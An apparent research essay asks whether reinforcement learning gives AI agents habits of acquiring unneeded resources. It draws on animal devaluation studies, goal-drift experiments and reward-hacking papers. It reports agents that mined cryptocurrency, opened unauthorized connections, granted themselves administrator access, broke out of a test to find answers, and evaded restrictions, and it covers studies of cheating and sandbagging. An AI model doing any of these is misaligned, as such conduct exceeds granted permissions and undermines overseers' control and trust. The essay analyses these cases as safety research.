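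The researchers tested several remedies. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the cheating in the first place. The most surprising remedy was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model kept cheating, but the wider misbehavior mostly did not appear. The same rewarded actions therefore had different effects depending on how the model understood them, which is hard to explain if reinforcement strengthens only actions. This suggests that an agent told to take whatever processors it likes might generalize differently from one that takes them against instructions.

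Azarbal and colleagues reached a related result in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They prompted a model to cheat on programming tasks, discarded every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the honest answers without the prompt. It then cheated more often than before. The model was trained by imitation, but imitating only the successful attempts is close to using a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. The honest answers apparently still showed the prompt's influence, for instance in reasoning that focused on how to pass the tests. By the same logic, an agent rewarded on attempts in which it considered taking processors and decided not to could become more likely to take them. That extension is speculative, and the experiment's training was unusual because the prompt used to generate the answers was removed for training.

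Other evidence points to narrower effects. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, placed models in four "vulnerability games," each with a loophole that let them earn reward without doing the task as intended. In one, for example, they could alter an exposed score field. In others, they could exaggerate their confidence in an answer or behave safely only in situations that looked like tests. The models often found the loopholes, and sometimes their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only performance would have missed the problem.

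The learned tricks transferred to other games in ways that were, in the study's words, "structured but limited." *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, which seems to be an earlier version, used five games and described the tricks as "generalizable skills." The more cautious wording is probably more accurate, and it is also closer to what shard theory would predict.

### Does the model have its score in mind?

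A model that alters its own score might be pursuing reward, or it might have learned just to change that particular field. Either would explain the alteration, since training rewarded it. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model a series of easier opportunities to cheat, gradually leading it toward tampering with its reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, much less often than one would expect if it cared mainly about reward and could see how to raise it.

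But the result doesn't show that models ignore how they will be scored. A model could care about its score and still avoid tampering because it expected someone to notice, or because other training had taught it not to. Reading its reasoning doesn't settle whether it cares about its score either. Højmark and colleagues argued in 2026 that a model can write about reward for several reasons.

Turner would change his mind if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that, more than 70 percent of the time and across varied tasks, chose reward over finishing the task by interfering with the reward signal. This is a demanding standard, since it would exclude a model that worked out what the grader would check on every task and did only that, without touching the reward function.

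### From math problems to resources

Most of these experiments rewarded correct answers to math or programming problems, and none of the studies on language models measured whether an agent took computing power, credentials or permissions that it didn't need. They do offer evidence about the steps that a resource-acquiring habit would require. A pretrained model can usually produce the behavior before reinforcement. Reinforcement can then make a rare behavior routine, including useless details along with useful ones.

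Even if reinforcement only amplifies behaviors a model already has, it could turn a rare behavior into a habit. Training could raise the rate at which a model requests processors it doesn't need from one attempt in 200, a minor nuisance, to 190 in 200, without adding a new behavior in the sense under dispute. It also takes many tests to establish that the original model already had the behavior. At a rate of one in 200, 20 attempts would have less than a 10 percent chance of including such a request, and a researcher would need about 600 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

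Reinforcement suppresses some behaviors from pretraining as it amplifies others, so even if pretraining text is full of characters who grab power, reinforcement won't necessarily amplify that behavior. The models trained by Zhao and colleagues came out of pretraining with several ways of solving a problem and lost nearly all but one during reinforcement. Gandhi's models gave up habits that many human problem-solvers find useful. A tendency to take resources could also disappear. Whether it does depends on the tasks that developers use, and experiments on arithmetic can't settle it.

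## How does a reinforced habit differ from a planned subgoal?

An agent that requests extra processors on 190 jobs out of 200 might be repeating what it did in training, or it might work out each time that the processors will help. The difference lies in what the network computes before it acts. A habit links a situation directly to an action. In a softmax policy, past updates have given the request a high score in that situation, which makes the request likely regardless of what it would now achieve. A plan uses a model of consequences:

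$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s') + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here *P* is the agent's prediction of which situation *s*′ will follow action *a*, and *R* is the value it places on that situation. *Q* is the value of the action, assuming the agent makes the best choices afterward. *Q* changes as soon as the agent learns that a prediction or valuation was wrong, whereas the score behind a habit changes only when training updates the weights.

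Psychologists argued over the same distinction in animals. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, while Edward Tolman held that an animal learns what its action leads to. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that, on Tolman's account, a rat should press a lever less if it stops wanting the food or if pressing stops producing it. On Thorndike's account, the food strengthens the response but is not part of what the rat learns, so a change in the food's value should not affect the rat's behavior until it presses again and experiences the new value.

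### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever without giving them food. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

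Both groups had acquired an aversion to a food, so the free food shows that the aversion had to be to the food the lever brought. The rats received no food during the test, so they could not learn there that the lever now brought something unpleasant. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately: that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. They call behavior that changes in the test *goal-directed* and behavior that continues *habitual*.

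According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams found that rats keep pressing if they have had much more training. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the change as a transfer of control between two systems in the brain. One searches through the likely consequences of an action, as in the equation above. The other stores, or caches, a single number for how much reward the action has tended to bring. If pressing has always led to food worth 1, its cached value is 1 and stays at 1 when the food becomes worthless, whereas a search would immediately give 0.

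In their model, the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. Search makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early in training. But each step of search adds some error, so a well-practiced cached value eventually becomes more reliable for actions several steps away from the reward. This fits two other findings that Daw and colleagues discuss. Rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training if they had two actions that earned two different foods, and also in the last action before eating. A request for processors at the start of every job is the kind of step that should become habitual on this account, because it is simple, frequent and far from the reward. (A language model may not have two separate systems, so this is a guide to where to look, not a prediction.)

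An animal can also fail the test for reasons other than habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, then made them ill. The next day, the rats performed less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test cut back on the first action too. Rats that had not tasted it again apparently did not yet know that they disliked it.

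Studies of people have had similar trouble. Long training failed to produce habits in the five experiments in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) compared one and three days of training in 107 students, and devalued a reward by making it lose the students money. The extra training had no effect, and students who misunderstood the devaluation instructions were more likely to keep responding as if by habit. Some of what looked like habit was therefore deliberate pursuit of a reward that people still thought was worth having.

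### The same test for a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent passes its tests on 80 percent of jobs with extra processors and on 50 percent without them, and waiting for the processors reduces its reward by 0.01. After training, researchers freeze the weights and add to each job a true notice that the tests now run on a single processor, so extra ones can't speed them up. They don't show the agent any scores. In a control condition, the notice is about something the agent gets without asking, such as disk space.

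Before the notice, a planning agent gains 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29 by requesting processors. Afterward it loses 0.01, so it should stop. But if it gives the notice a probability *m* of being wrong, the request is worth 0.3*m* − 0.01, which is positive whenever *m* is above about 3 percent. A slightly suspicious planner would keep requesting and look as though it had a habit. If the agent lost 0.1 by waiting instead, it would keep requesting only if it gave the notice more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The test works only if the agent loses a noticeable amount by making requests and researchers check that it believes the notice.

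The test also needs to separate a habit of making requests from a third possibility, that the agent has come to value processors for themselves. An agent like that would never work out what the processors were for, so it would have an acquisitive habit in the broad sense, but it might plan carefully how to get them. Changing the command that obtains processors helps to distinguish the three:

| Situation | Habitual request | Planned subgoal | Processors valued for themselves |
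|---|---|---|---|
| A notice explains that extra processors can't help | Keeps requesting | Stops, if it believes the notice | Keeps requesting |
| Processors help, but only a new command obtains them | Tries the old command or skips the step | Finds the new command | Finds the new command |
| Processors can't help, and only a new command obtains them | Tries the old command or skips the step | Doesn't bother | Finds the new command |
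| The job is done, and keeping the processors costs money | Releases them only if training reinforced that step | Releases them | Keeps them |

An agent with a false belief about processors would behave like the planner once it accepted the correction. Persistence alone doesn't distinguish these cases. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considered using how long a model keeps taking measurements as a sign of commitment to its goal, but warned that models can get stuck repeating the same output.

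Adams and Dickinson changed the value of the final reward, whereas the notice breaks the connection between processors and a reward that is still worth having. This difference matters because some learners fall between habit and planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses one that stores predictions of which situations will follow from its present one and combines them with the current value of each. It would adapt in the rats' test without searching ahead, but not in the processor test, because its stored predictions would still link the request to passing. Researchers could run a second version in which processors still work but the user plans to throw the code away. A full planner would adapt to both notices, the intermediate learner only to the second, and a pure habit to neither.

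Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, proposed but did not run a similar experiment to compare two theories of compulsive behavior. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalue the outcome, either by telling the agent that it has lost its value or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. If only the long-trained copy keeps responding and still has accurate knowledge of which response earns which outcome, the result points to excessive habit. If both copies keep responding and have poor knowledge of the outcomes, the problem is weak planning.

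They don't think researchers can distinguish a habit from a planned subgoal by behavior alone, because a network can solve such a simple task in many ways. A language model has also read about habits and might act out what it has read. To check for this, they would give an untrained copy a written account of the training and see whether it behaves the same way. If it does, researchers can't conclude from the experiment that the training itself produced the habit. The most informative step would be to switch off the pathway from the cue to the response inside the network. If the agent then responds sensibly to the devaluation, the habit had been overriding its knowledge. This test requires researchers to find a separate pathway for the habit, which may not exist.

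A model that stops requesting processors after a notice describes them as useless might not be planning. It may have learned to avoid anything described that way. Varying the notice's wording, or letting the model discover from a slow test run that processors make no difference, would make that shortcut less likely to work.

### Reward alone can produce a planner

Experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban show that model-free reinforcement learning can produce more than habitual behavior, although neuroscientists often use it to model habits. GRPO and PPO are also model-free, but that doesn't limit them to producing habits.

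In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a model-free method to train a network to play it. They counted the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. Simple classifiers that they trained on the network's internal activity could predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction.

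These predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, its internal routes became more accurate. In some levels, the agent seemed to begin with an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one. The researchers also built levels with a short and a long route, then altered the network's activity to represent the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route on 90 to 99 percent of levels that tested its own path, and on 56 to 81 percent of those that tested a box's path. Random changes of similar size led to the long route on at most 34 percent.

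*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network extends possible routes forward from each box and backward from each target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network therefore contains part of a model of how moves change the board, although the training method did not supply one.

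The agent also compares routes by a different standard than its training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values the network assigns to routes don't include this penalty. The agent prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. This difference is harmless, but it shows that training on a reward can produce a planner that doesn't contain a copy of the reward function.

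A policy-gradient update can strengthen either a habit of gathering resources or the ability to work out when to gather them, and we can't tell which from the training method alone. Behavior can also be partly habitual and partly planned. The Sokoban agent is flexible about routes, but training fixed its aim of getting boxes onto targets, and nobody can tell it that the aim has become worthless. Bush and colleagues caution that they don't know whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment. Their main network's internal layout matched the game's grid, which probably helped.

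### Plans that training has reinforced

A language model can also plan in writing before it acts. A coding agent might write that the tests are slow, that more processors would speed them up, and that it should request some. If the attempt succeeds, GRPO makes every token of that reasoning more likely, along with the command. The training could teach the model to consider whether it needs more processors, or to write the same reasoning at the start of every job.

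The notice can help to tell these apart. If the model's request depends on its reasoning, then learning that processors can't help should change what it writes and lead it to leave out the request. If it writes the usual justification anyway, the justification is part of the habit. If it writes that processors are useless but still requests them, the request doesn't depend on the reasoning. Researchers could also examine the network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that read information about goals from an agent's activity before and after it reasons. If a probe could predict a useless request before the model wrote anything, and the notice didn't change that prediction, the reasoning would probably have little effect on the request.

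### From means to end

A step that began as part of a plan can become a habit. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of learning to drive. A beginner plans each maneuver, while an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

Training can favor the same shift in a language model if deliberation itself reduces reward, for example through a penalty for long answers or a greater risk of reaching the length limit. In the earlier example, where each request for processors reduced reward by 0.01, choosing when to request them earned only 0.007 more on average than requesting them every time. If working out which tasks need them reduces average reward by more than that, training favors the automatic request. If requests carry no penalty, even a tiny penalty for deliberation makes the habit the better policy.

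An agent can perform a step automatically without valuing it. Philosophers and psychologists have described a further change, in which a means becomes an end. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill observed that money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself, and can want to have it more than they want to spend it. He did not regard this change as a defect, because he thought people could come to love virtue in a similar way. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport gave the name *functional autonomy* to motives that have become independent of the needs they first served. His examples included a former sailor who longs for the sea and a miser who keeps adding to a useless hoard.

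A functionally autonomous motive survives without its original reward, whereas a dog stops working for the clicker once the treats stop. A deployed language model has something like this autonomy by default, because a motive learned in training can't fade for lack of reward while the weights stay fixed. The motive may or may not survive further training.

Training could turn a means into an end if processors helped on every task. An agent that wanted processors only to pass the tests and one that also wanted them for their own sake would then make the same requests and receive the same reward. The two agents would behave differently on tasks where processors were useless and expensive. If the reward function directly rewards acquiring processors, they are an end from the start of training. Russell's coffee robot protects itself only so that it can fetch the coffee, whereas an agent that had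 come to value its own survival would still protect itself after finishing its task.

### A temporary goal that outlasts its purpose

AI safety researchers call the adoption of a means as a permanent goal *intrinsification*. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., AIES 2025) looked for early signs of it in language models running a simulated investment fund. Each model's prompt included the final goal of reducing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and an instruction to maximize profit first, until the fund reached a set size. The model then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, buy low-emission stocks and sell the polluting ones.

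The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 trading quarters, and the researchers scored the next 10 quarters. One score measured whether the model bought the wrong stocks, and the other measured whether it failed to sell the ones it already held. Both scores ranged from 0 to 1, relative to how the same model behaved without a profit phase.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it scored 0.72 for failing to sell in the hardest version, which combined the longest profit phase with messages urging it to keep pursuing profit. Failing to sell was generally more common than buying the wrong stocks. A coding agent would show the same pattern if it stopped requesting processors at the end of a job but didn't release the ones it had.

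Some models also described their goals differently afterward. Without the messages about profit, models that no longer stated the original goal nearly always described a mixture of profit and emissions. Profit may have started to shift from a means to an end, or the models may have been summarizing what they had just been doing.

The researchers then investigated what caused the drift. In one test, they kept the portfolio a model had built during the profit phase but erased its conversation history, except for the original instructions. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. In another test, they replaced the model's past actions with random strings, and the models became more likely to produce similar nonsense as the number of examples grew. The main cause seems to be that models copy patterns from their recent history, though Arike and colleagues call the second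 test only suggestive.

The study therefore tests persistence within a single context, not after training. The models' weights never changed, their goals came from a prompt, and no reward strengthened the pursuit of profit. The drift resembles a habit in another sense, because a model that copies its own past actions is repeating itself. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent theories of human habit emphasize repetition and question whether habits are the same as model-free learning. But the drift disappears when someone clears the model's record of its actions, whereas a habit from reinforcement learning would remain in the weights.

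Later models do better, but the problem remains. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested models from 2025 in the same simulation, with emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the final one. The newer models consistently noticed when to switch goals, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had trouble switching. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the final goal within 10 quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones.

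When a model knows the goal but fails to act on it, that looks more like habit than a new desire. When the researchers changed the goal in the prompt partway through a run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal in its standard mode, but usually switched when it reasoned in writing first. However, reasoning did not reliably help the same model recover after it took over from GPT-4o mini.

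To test for a reinforced habit, researchers could train an agent with rewards over thousands of attempts in which raising money helped it reach some further goal. They would then give it an empty history and a job for which money was useless.

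## Have trained models acquired resources that their tasks did not need?

Developers have reported at least one apparent case. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an open-source language-model agent that writes code and runs commands. During the work, an agent used the team's graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

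The team discovered this early one morning, when a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach Alibaba's internal network. They first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team checked the agent's logs and found that it had started the commands responsible.

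### What the mining shows about reinforcement

Wang and colleagues call these acts "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization," but they do not establish that reinforcement learning caused them. They don't compare the agent's behavior before and after that training, say how many attempts involved mining, or show that those attempts earned more reward. They analyzed the logs statistically, but from that analysis they present only a way of sorting safety problems into three categories.

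A direct link between the reward and the mining is unlikely, because ROME earned reward only when an attempt passed all of its tests, and mining doesn't help a program pass tests. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described the mining as a way to get a high score, but nothing in the team's account supports that.

Training could still have strengthened mining by accident, because the team's method builds on REINFORCE, which also credits useless steps. The team's method groups steps into chunks that each end in a command, and gives later chunks more credit. If each chunk got 5 percent less credit than the one after it, a mining command 20 chunks before the end would still get 36 percent of the last command's credit. But like the coding agent's useless requests, mining would have become more common only by luck, or because it tended to occur in attempts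 that passed for other reasons.

It is also unclear which model did the mining. Before reinforcement learning, ROME was trained on many recorded attempts by stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen model. A commenter on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that one of these stronger models had done the mining, because Wang and colleagues describe the incident in a section about preparing data and say they used the resulting safety examples in later training. But they also mention reinforcement learning records and "iterative RL optimization," so the timing remains ambiguous.

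According to the LessWrong post, the agent had concluded that money would help with its task. Other commenters objected that the team never gives a motive. "Instrumental" could mean that the mining was a step toward some goal, or only that it was a by-product of using tools. Language models are also trained on many accounts of intruders who hijack servers to mine cryptocurrency, and the agent might have imitated those intruders.

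Another comment quotes a post on X, supposedly from Alibaba, which says that the agent was asked to investigate unusual processor use on a server and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. According to the post, everything stayed inside an isolated test environment. This conflicts with the team's own account, in which the agent really diverted processors and reached an outside computer. If the post is right, the mining was a strange way of doing the task rather than an acquisition of resources.

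According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers responded to the incident by tightening the restrictions on the model. The incident is weak evidence for a reinforced habit, because nobody has shown that reinforcement made the behavior more common.

### Asking models what they would do

Researchers have also questioned models to look for a general tendency to acquire resources. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of test questions for other models. Larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources, and models with more training on human feedback expressed a greater desire to avoid being shut down. However, a model that expresses a desire for more computing power won't necessarily take any.

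In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He and colleagues asked more directly whether reinforcement learning makes models pursue instrumental goals. They compared models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, with models trained on human feedback. The reasoning models showed stronger tendencies toward such goals, according to the summary by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee in *Alignment Tampering* (2026).

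This comparison has several confounds. Models from different developers differ in size, pretraining data and safety training, any of which could explain a gap. Training on human feedback is usually reinforcement learning too, so the study compared two kinds of reward and had no group trained without reward. A model that reasons better may also just be better at thinking of clever strategies when a scenario encourages them.

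The test, InstrumentalEval, has little to do with surplus resources. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) describes it as 76 handwritten scenarios in six categories: avoiding shutdown, hacking or gaining privileges, self-replication, avoiding monitoring, strategic alignment, and deception. Gaining privileges is the closest to acquiring resources. The models write a response to each scenario, and a judge can count a response as instrumental even if it only proposes or endorses such a strategy.

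Hoscilowicz used the same scenarios to find out how easily a prompt can change the result. He tested three versions of Qwen3 at two sizes: a base model straight from pretraining, an "Instruct" version trained to follow instructions, and a "Thinking" version trained for longer reasoning. He added one of two short suffixes to each prompt. One told the model to put finishing its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent, accept human overrides and avoid things like deception, replication and using credentials. Another language model then judged the responses:

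| Model | Instrumental responses with the encouraging suffix | With the forbidding suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% |

The larger Instruct model's rate fell from 81.69 to 2.82 percent when the prompt's suffix changed from encouraging the behavior to forbidding it. Hoscilowicz did not report a rate without a suffix, so we don't know how much each suffix contributed to the difference. The encouraging suffix came close to asking the model to acquire resources, so a model that did so was partly following instructions.

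The result counts against a habit so rigid that instructions can't affect it, but it doesn't rule out one that instructions can override. In the simple model of competing shards, where influences add up, going from 2.82 to 81.69 percent takes a change of about 5 in the log-odds, as much as the imaginary acquisitive shard contributed at full strength. An instruction forbidding the behavior could therefore hide a strong habit that would return when a user left the instruction out. The suffixes also didn't change whether the resources were useful, so this was not a version of the devaluation test.

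The comparison between versions of Qwen3 is more informative about training, because they come from the same family. At both sizes, the trained versions gave more instrumental responses than the base model when the suffix encouraged them and far fewer when it forbade them. Training seems to have made the models more responsive to instructions in either direction. Under the encouraging suffix, the Thinking version gave more instrumental responses than the Instruct version at the smaller size but fewer at the larger size, so these results don't show a consistent effect of training for reasoning.

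These numbers are rough. The percentages for the Instruct and Thinking versions are each based on 71 scored responses, so the two versions differ by only six or seven responses. Hoscilowicz warns against interpreting differences of a few points. Part of the drop under the forbidding suffix came from outright refusals, which made up about a fifth of the larger trained models' responses.

### Planting a tendency to ask for resources

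Hahm and colleagues gave models a bias and then checked whether ordinary preference training would strengthen it. They tested nine biases, including sexism, promoting Nike, and asking the user for information or resources.

For each bias, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing the words "can you" in two ways. About half the responses were good and showed the bias, and the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings. They did not reward the bias itself, but it appeared in the better responses.

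The researchers studied the process most closely with a harmless bias toward using the word "AI." In 41.21 percent of the preference pairs, only the preferred response contained the word, while in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it usually preferred the version without "AI" when two responses were otherwise similar. Human raters showed the same pattern when they compared the model's responses. The preferences came from the quality of the responses, but the reward model could not separate quality from the presence of the word. When the researchers trained the language model with PPO, the share of its responses that contained "AI" rose from 19.4 percent to nearly 100 percent.

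The researchers tested the bias toward requesting resources with *best-of-N sampling* rather than PPO. In this method, a model writes *N* responses and the reward model picks one. All nine biases became more common as *N* increased. This shows that the reward model gave higher scores to responses that requested resources, but best-of-N sampling didn't strengthen the model's own habit of requesting them, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

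If a share *p* of the responses have the bias, and every biased response beats every unbiased one, the winner will be biased with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for pass@*k*. In a version of the "AI" experiment without the trigger phrase, the results came fairly close to this limit:

| Responses to choose from | Winners with the bias | If every biased response won |
|---|---|---|
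| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

Even a weak link between bias and quality was enough for selection to favor biased responses. When biased responses were slightly better, the share of winning responses that were biased rose from 11.0 to 33.2 percent as *N* went from 1 to 16. The share did not rise when the two kinds of response were about equally good. This supports the explanation, because it shows that selection did not favor the bias itself.

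A biased reward can also affect a model that never had the link. The researchers used PPO to train two other models on rewards learned from the original model's responses. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in the other. A company could pass on a habit this way if it trained a new model on preferences about an older model's answers.

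Like Barzdukas and colleagues with Alice and Bob, Hahm and colleagues created the bundle before reinforcement began, and left open whether such links arise in normal training. The link is at least plausible for resource requests, because a model that asks for more information before answering often gives a better answer, so raters might reward requests in general. But asking a user for a missing detail is useful, and very different from taking processors that nobody offered.

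### What developers have reported

In 2026, developers published many accounts of misbehaving agents, some involving money, credentials or access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI disclosed four cases in October involving financial, medical and government data. The company rated two of them critical but took months to discover and disclose them. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, reported earlier cases that included misused credentials.

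In most of the cases that developers describe in detail, the agent took something that helped with its task. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that took cryptocurrency tokens meant for testing software. This is closer to acquiring money than most incidents, but the agent took the tokens to finish its task. OpenAI described a security exercise, run by the testing company Irregular, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website and a setup mistake gave the models internet access. A model that targeted the real site could have mistaken it for part of the exercise, and such a mistake is different from a habit of gathering access.

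The most useful evidence about training comes from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI then reviewed the reasoning recorded while training the model mainly responsible. It found that the model had increasingly learned to probe systems it was not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded this.

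In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator access, changed the time directly and received a positive reward. Administrator access is a resource in the sense used here, and rewards like this could strengthen a tendency to seek it.

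OpenAI's graph shows such probing becoming more common over part of one training run. This is better evidence than the ROME incident because it follows one model through training and comes with examples of the behavior earning reward. It still isn't a controlled comparison, because the mix of tasks or the number of broken tools could have changed during the run, and either would affect how often an agent looked for another way.

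The pattern of misbehavior also suggests that the agents sought access when they needed it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and some of those may be impossible. The agents discussed tasks on an improvised message board, and 93 percent of those tasks were from the unsolved group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If the agents had gathered access out of indiscriminate habit, they should have done so more evenly across easy and hard tasks.

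A reinforced habit could still have played a part if being stuck triggered it. OpenAI thinks some of the behavior carried over from ordinary training. Its models learn to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they began to use improvised channels when it was unavailable. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat during the training run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

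In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from its released products reduced the tendency to break into systems during the cybersecurity test by a factor of more than 100. As with Hoscilowicz's suffixes, this shows that developers can suppress the behavior, but not that the underlying tendency is gone.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, discusses a model that spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions to publish results on GitHub, although its user had told it to post them only on Slack. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job. The project's general instructions did call for posting on GitHub, so the model was following one instruction over another. The newer and earlier models differed in more than their reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. OpenAI paused internal use of a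 new model after incidents like this one, and described the problem as unwanted actions taken "in pursuit of the user's goal."

We can't tell from incident reports how common acquisitive habits are. No one reports an agent for leaving a spare machine alone, and small acquisitions may go unreported too, since few companies would investigate an agent that asked for eight processors when it needed four. Apart from the mining, none of these reports clearly describes a model taking something that was useless for its task, and the mining has several possible explanations.

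### The comparison that would settle it

Wang and colleagues were well placed to check whether reinforcement caused ROME's mining, because they had run the model on candidate tasks before that stage of training to find ones of suitable difficulty. If the logs from those runs contained as much mining as the later ones, reinforcement did not create the behavior. If mining appeared only later, and became more common in runs with the same tasks and permissions, reinforcement would be a much more likely cause.

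Even that comparison would not show why the behavior spread. To find out, researchers would need to vary how useful resources are during training. They could train several copies of one model on the same programming tasks, with extra processors freely available. The processors would never help some copies, would help others on 30 percent of tasks, and would help the rest on every task. The researchers would then test all the copies, along with the original model, on tasks where extra processors were plainly useless.

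| Useless requests in the final test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More common only in copies trained where processors had helped | Rewarding useful requests produced a broader tendency |
| More common in all the trained copies, to the same degree | Training encouraged requests for some other reason |
| As common in the original model | The tendency came from pretraining |
| Rare in every model | Training did not produce the tendency under these conditions |

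The experiment needs the copies for which processors never helped, because without them a rise in useless requests might only mean that training had made the model more active or more willing to use its tools. The copies for which processors helped on 30 percent of tasks also matter, because they had the chance to learn when not to request processors.

The study would have to be fairly large. If the original model makes a useless request in one attempt out of 200 and a trained copy does so in three out of 200, researchers would need about 1,550 attempts from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They would also need several training runs under each condition, because chance can largely determine the result of a single run, as Mao and colleagues found with random rewards.

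If useless requests did become more common, the devaluation test could help show whether the copies were acting out of habit or had come to believe that processors always help. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a small penalty for each request. If the useless requests then did not appear, developers would have an easy way to prevent them.

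## How lasting is a reinforced habit once it has formed?

Suppose a developer found that training had left a coding agent with a habit of requesting processors it doesn't need. The habit will last as long as the weights stay fixed. Whether it lasts through further training depends on what changes. Requests may stop earning extra reward, they may start to reduce reward, or the new tasks may not involve processors at all.

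### When the reward for acquiring stops

As in the supplies example, a habit that no longer affects the reward tends to persist. When pressing a lever stops producing food, a rat presses it less and less, which psychologists call *extinction*. Unlike the rat, the agent still earns its full reward, because that reward is for working code.

The closer equivalent would be to give every attempt a reward of zero. If a critic still predicted a reward of 0.8, each attempt would have an advantage of about −0.8, and training would weaken whatever the agent did until the critic's prediction fell too. Under GRPO, attempts that all receive the same reward have advantages of zero, so even this would not weaken the habit.

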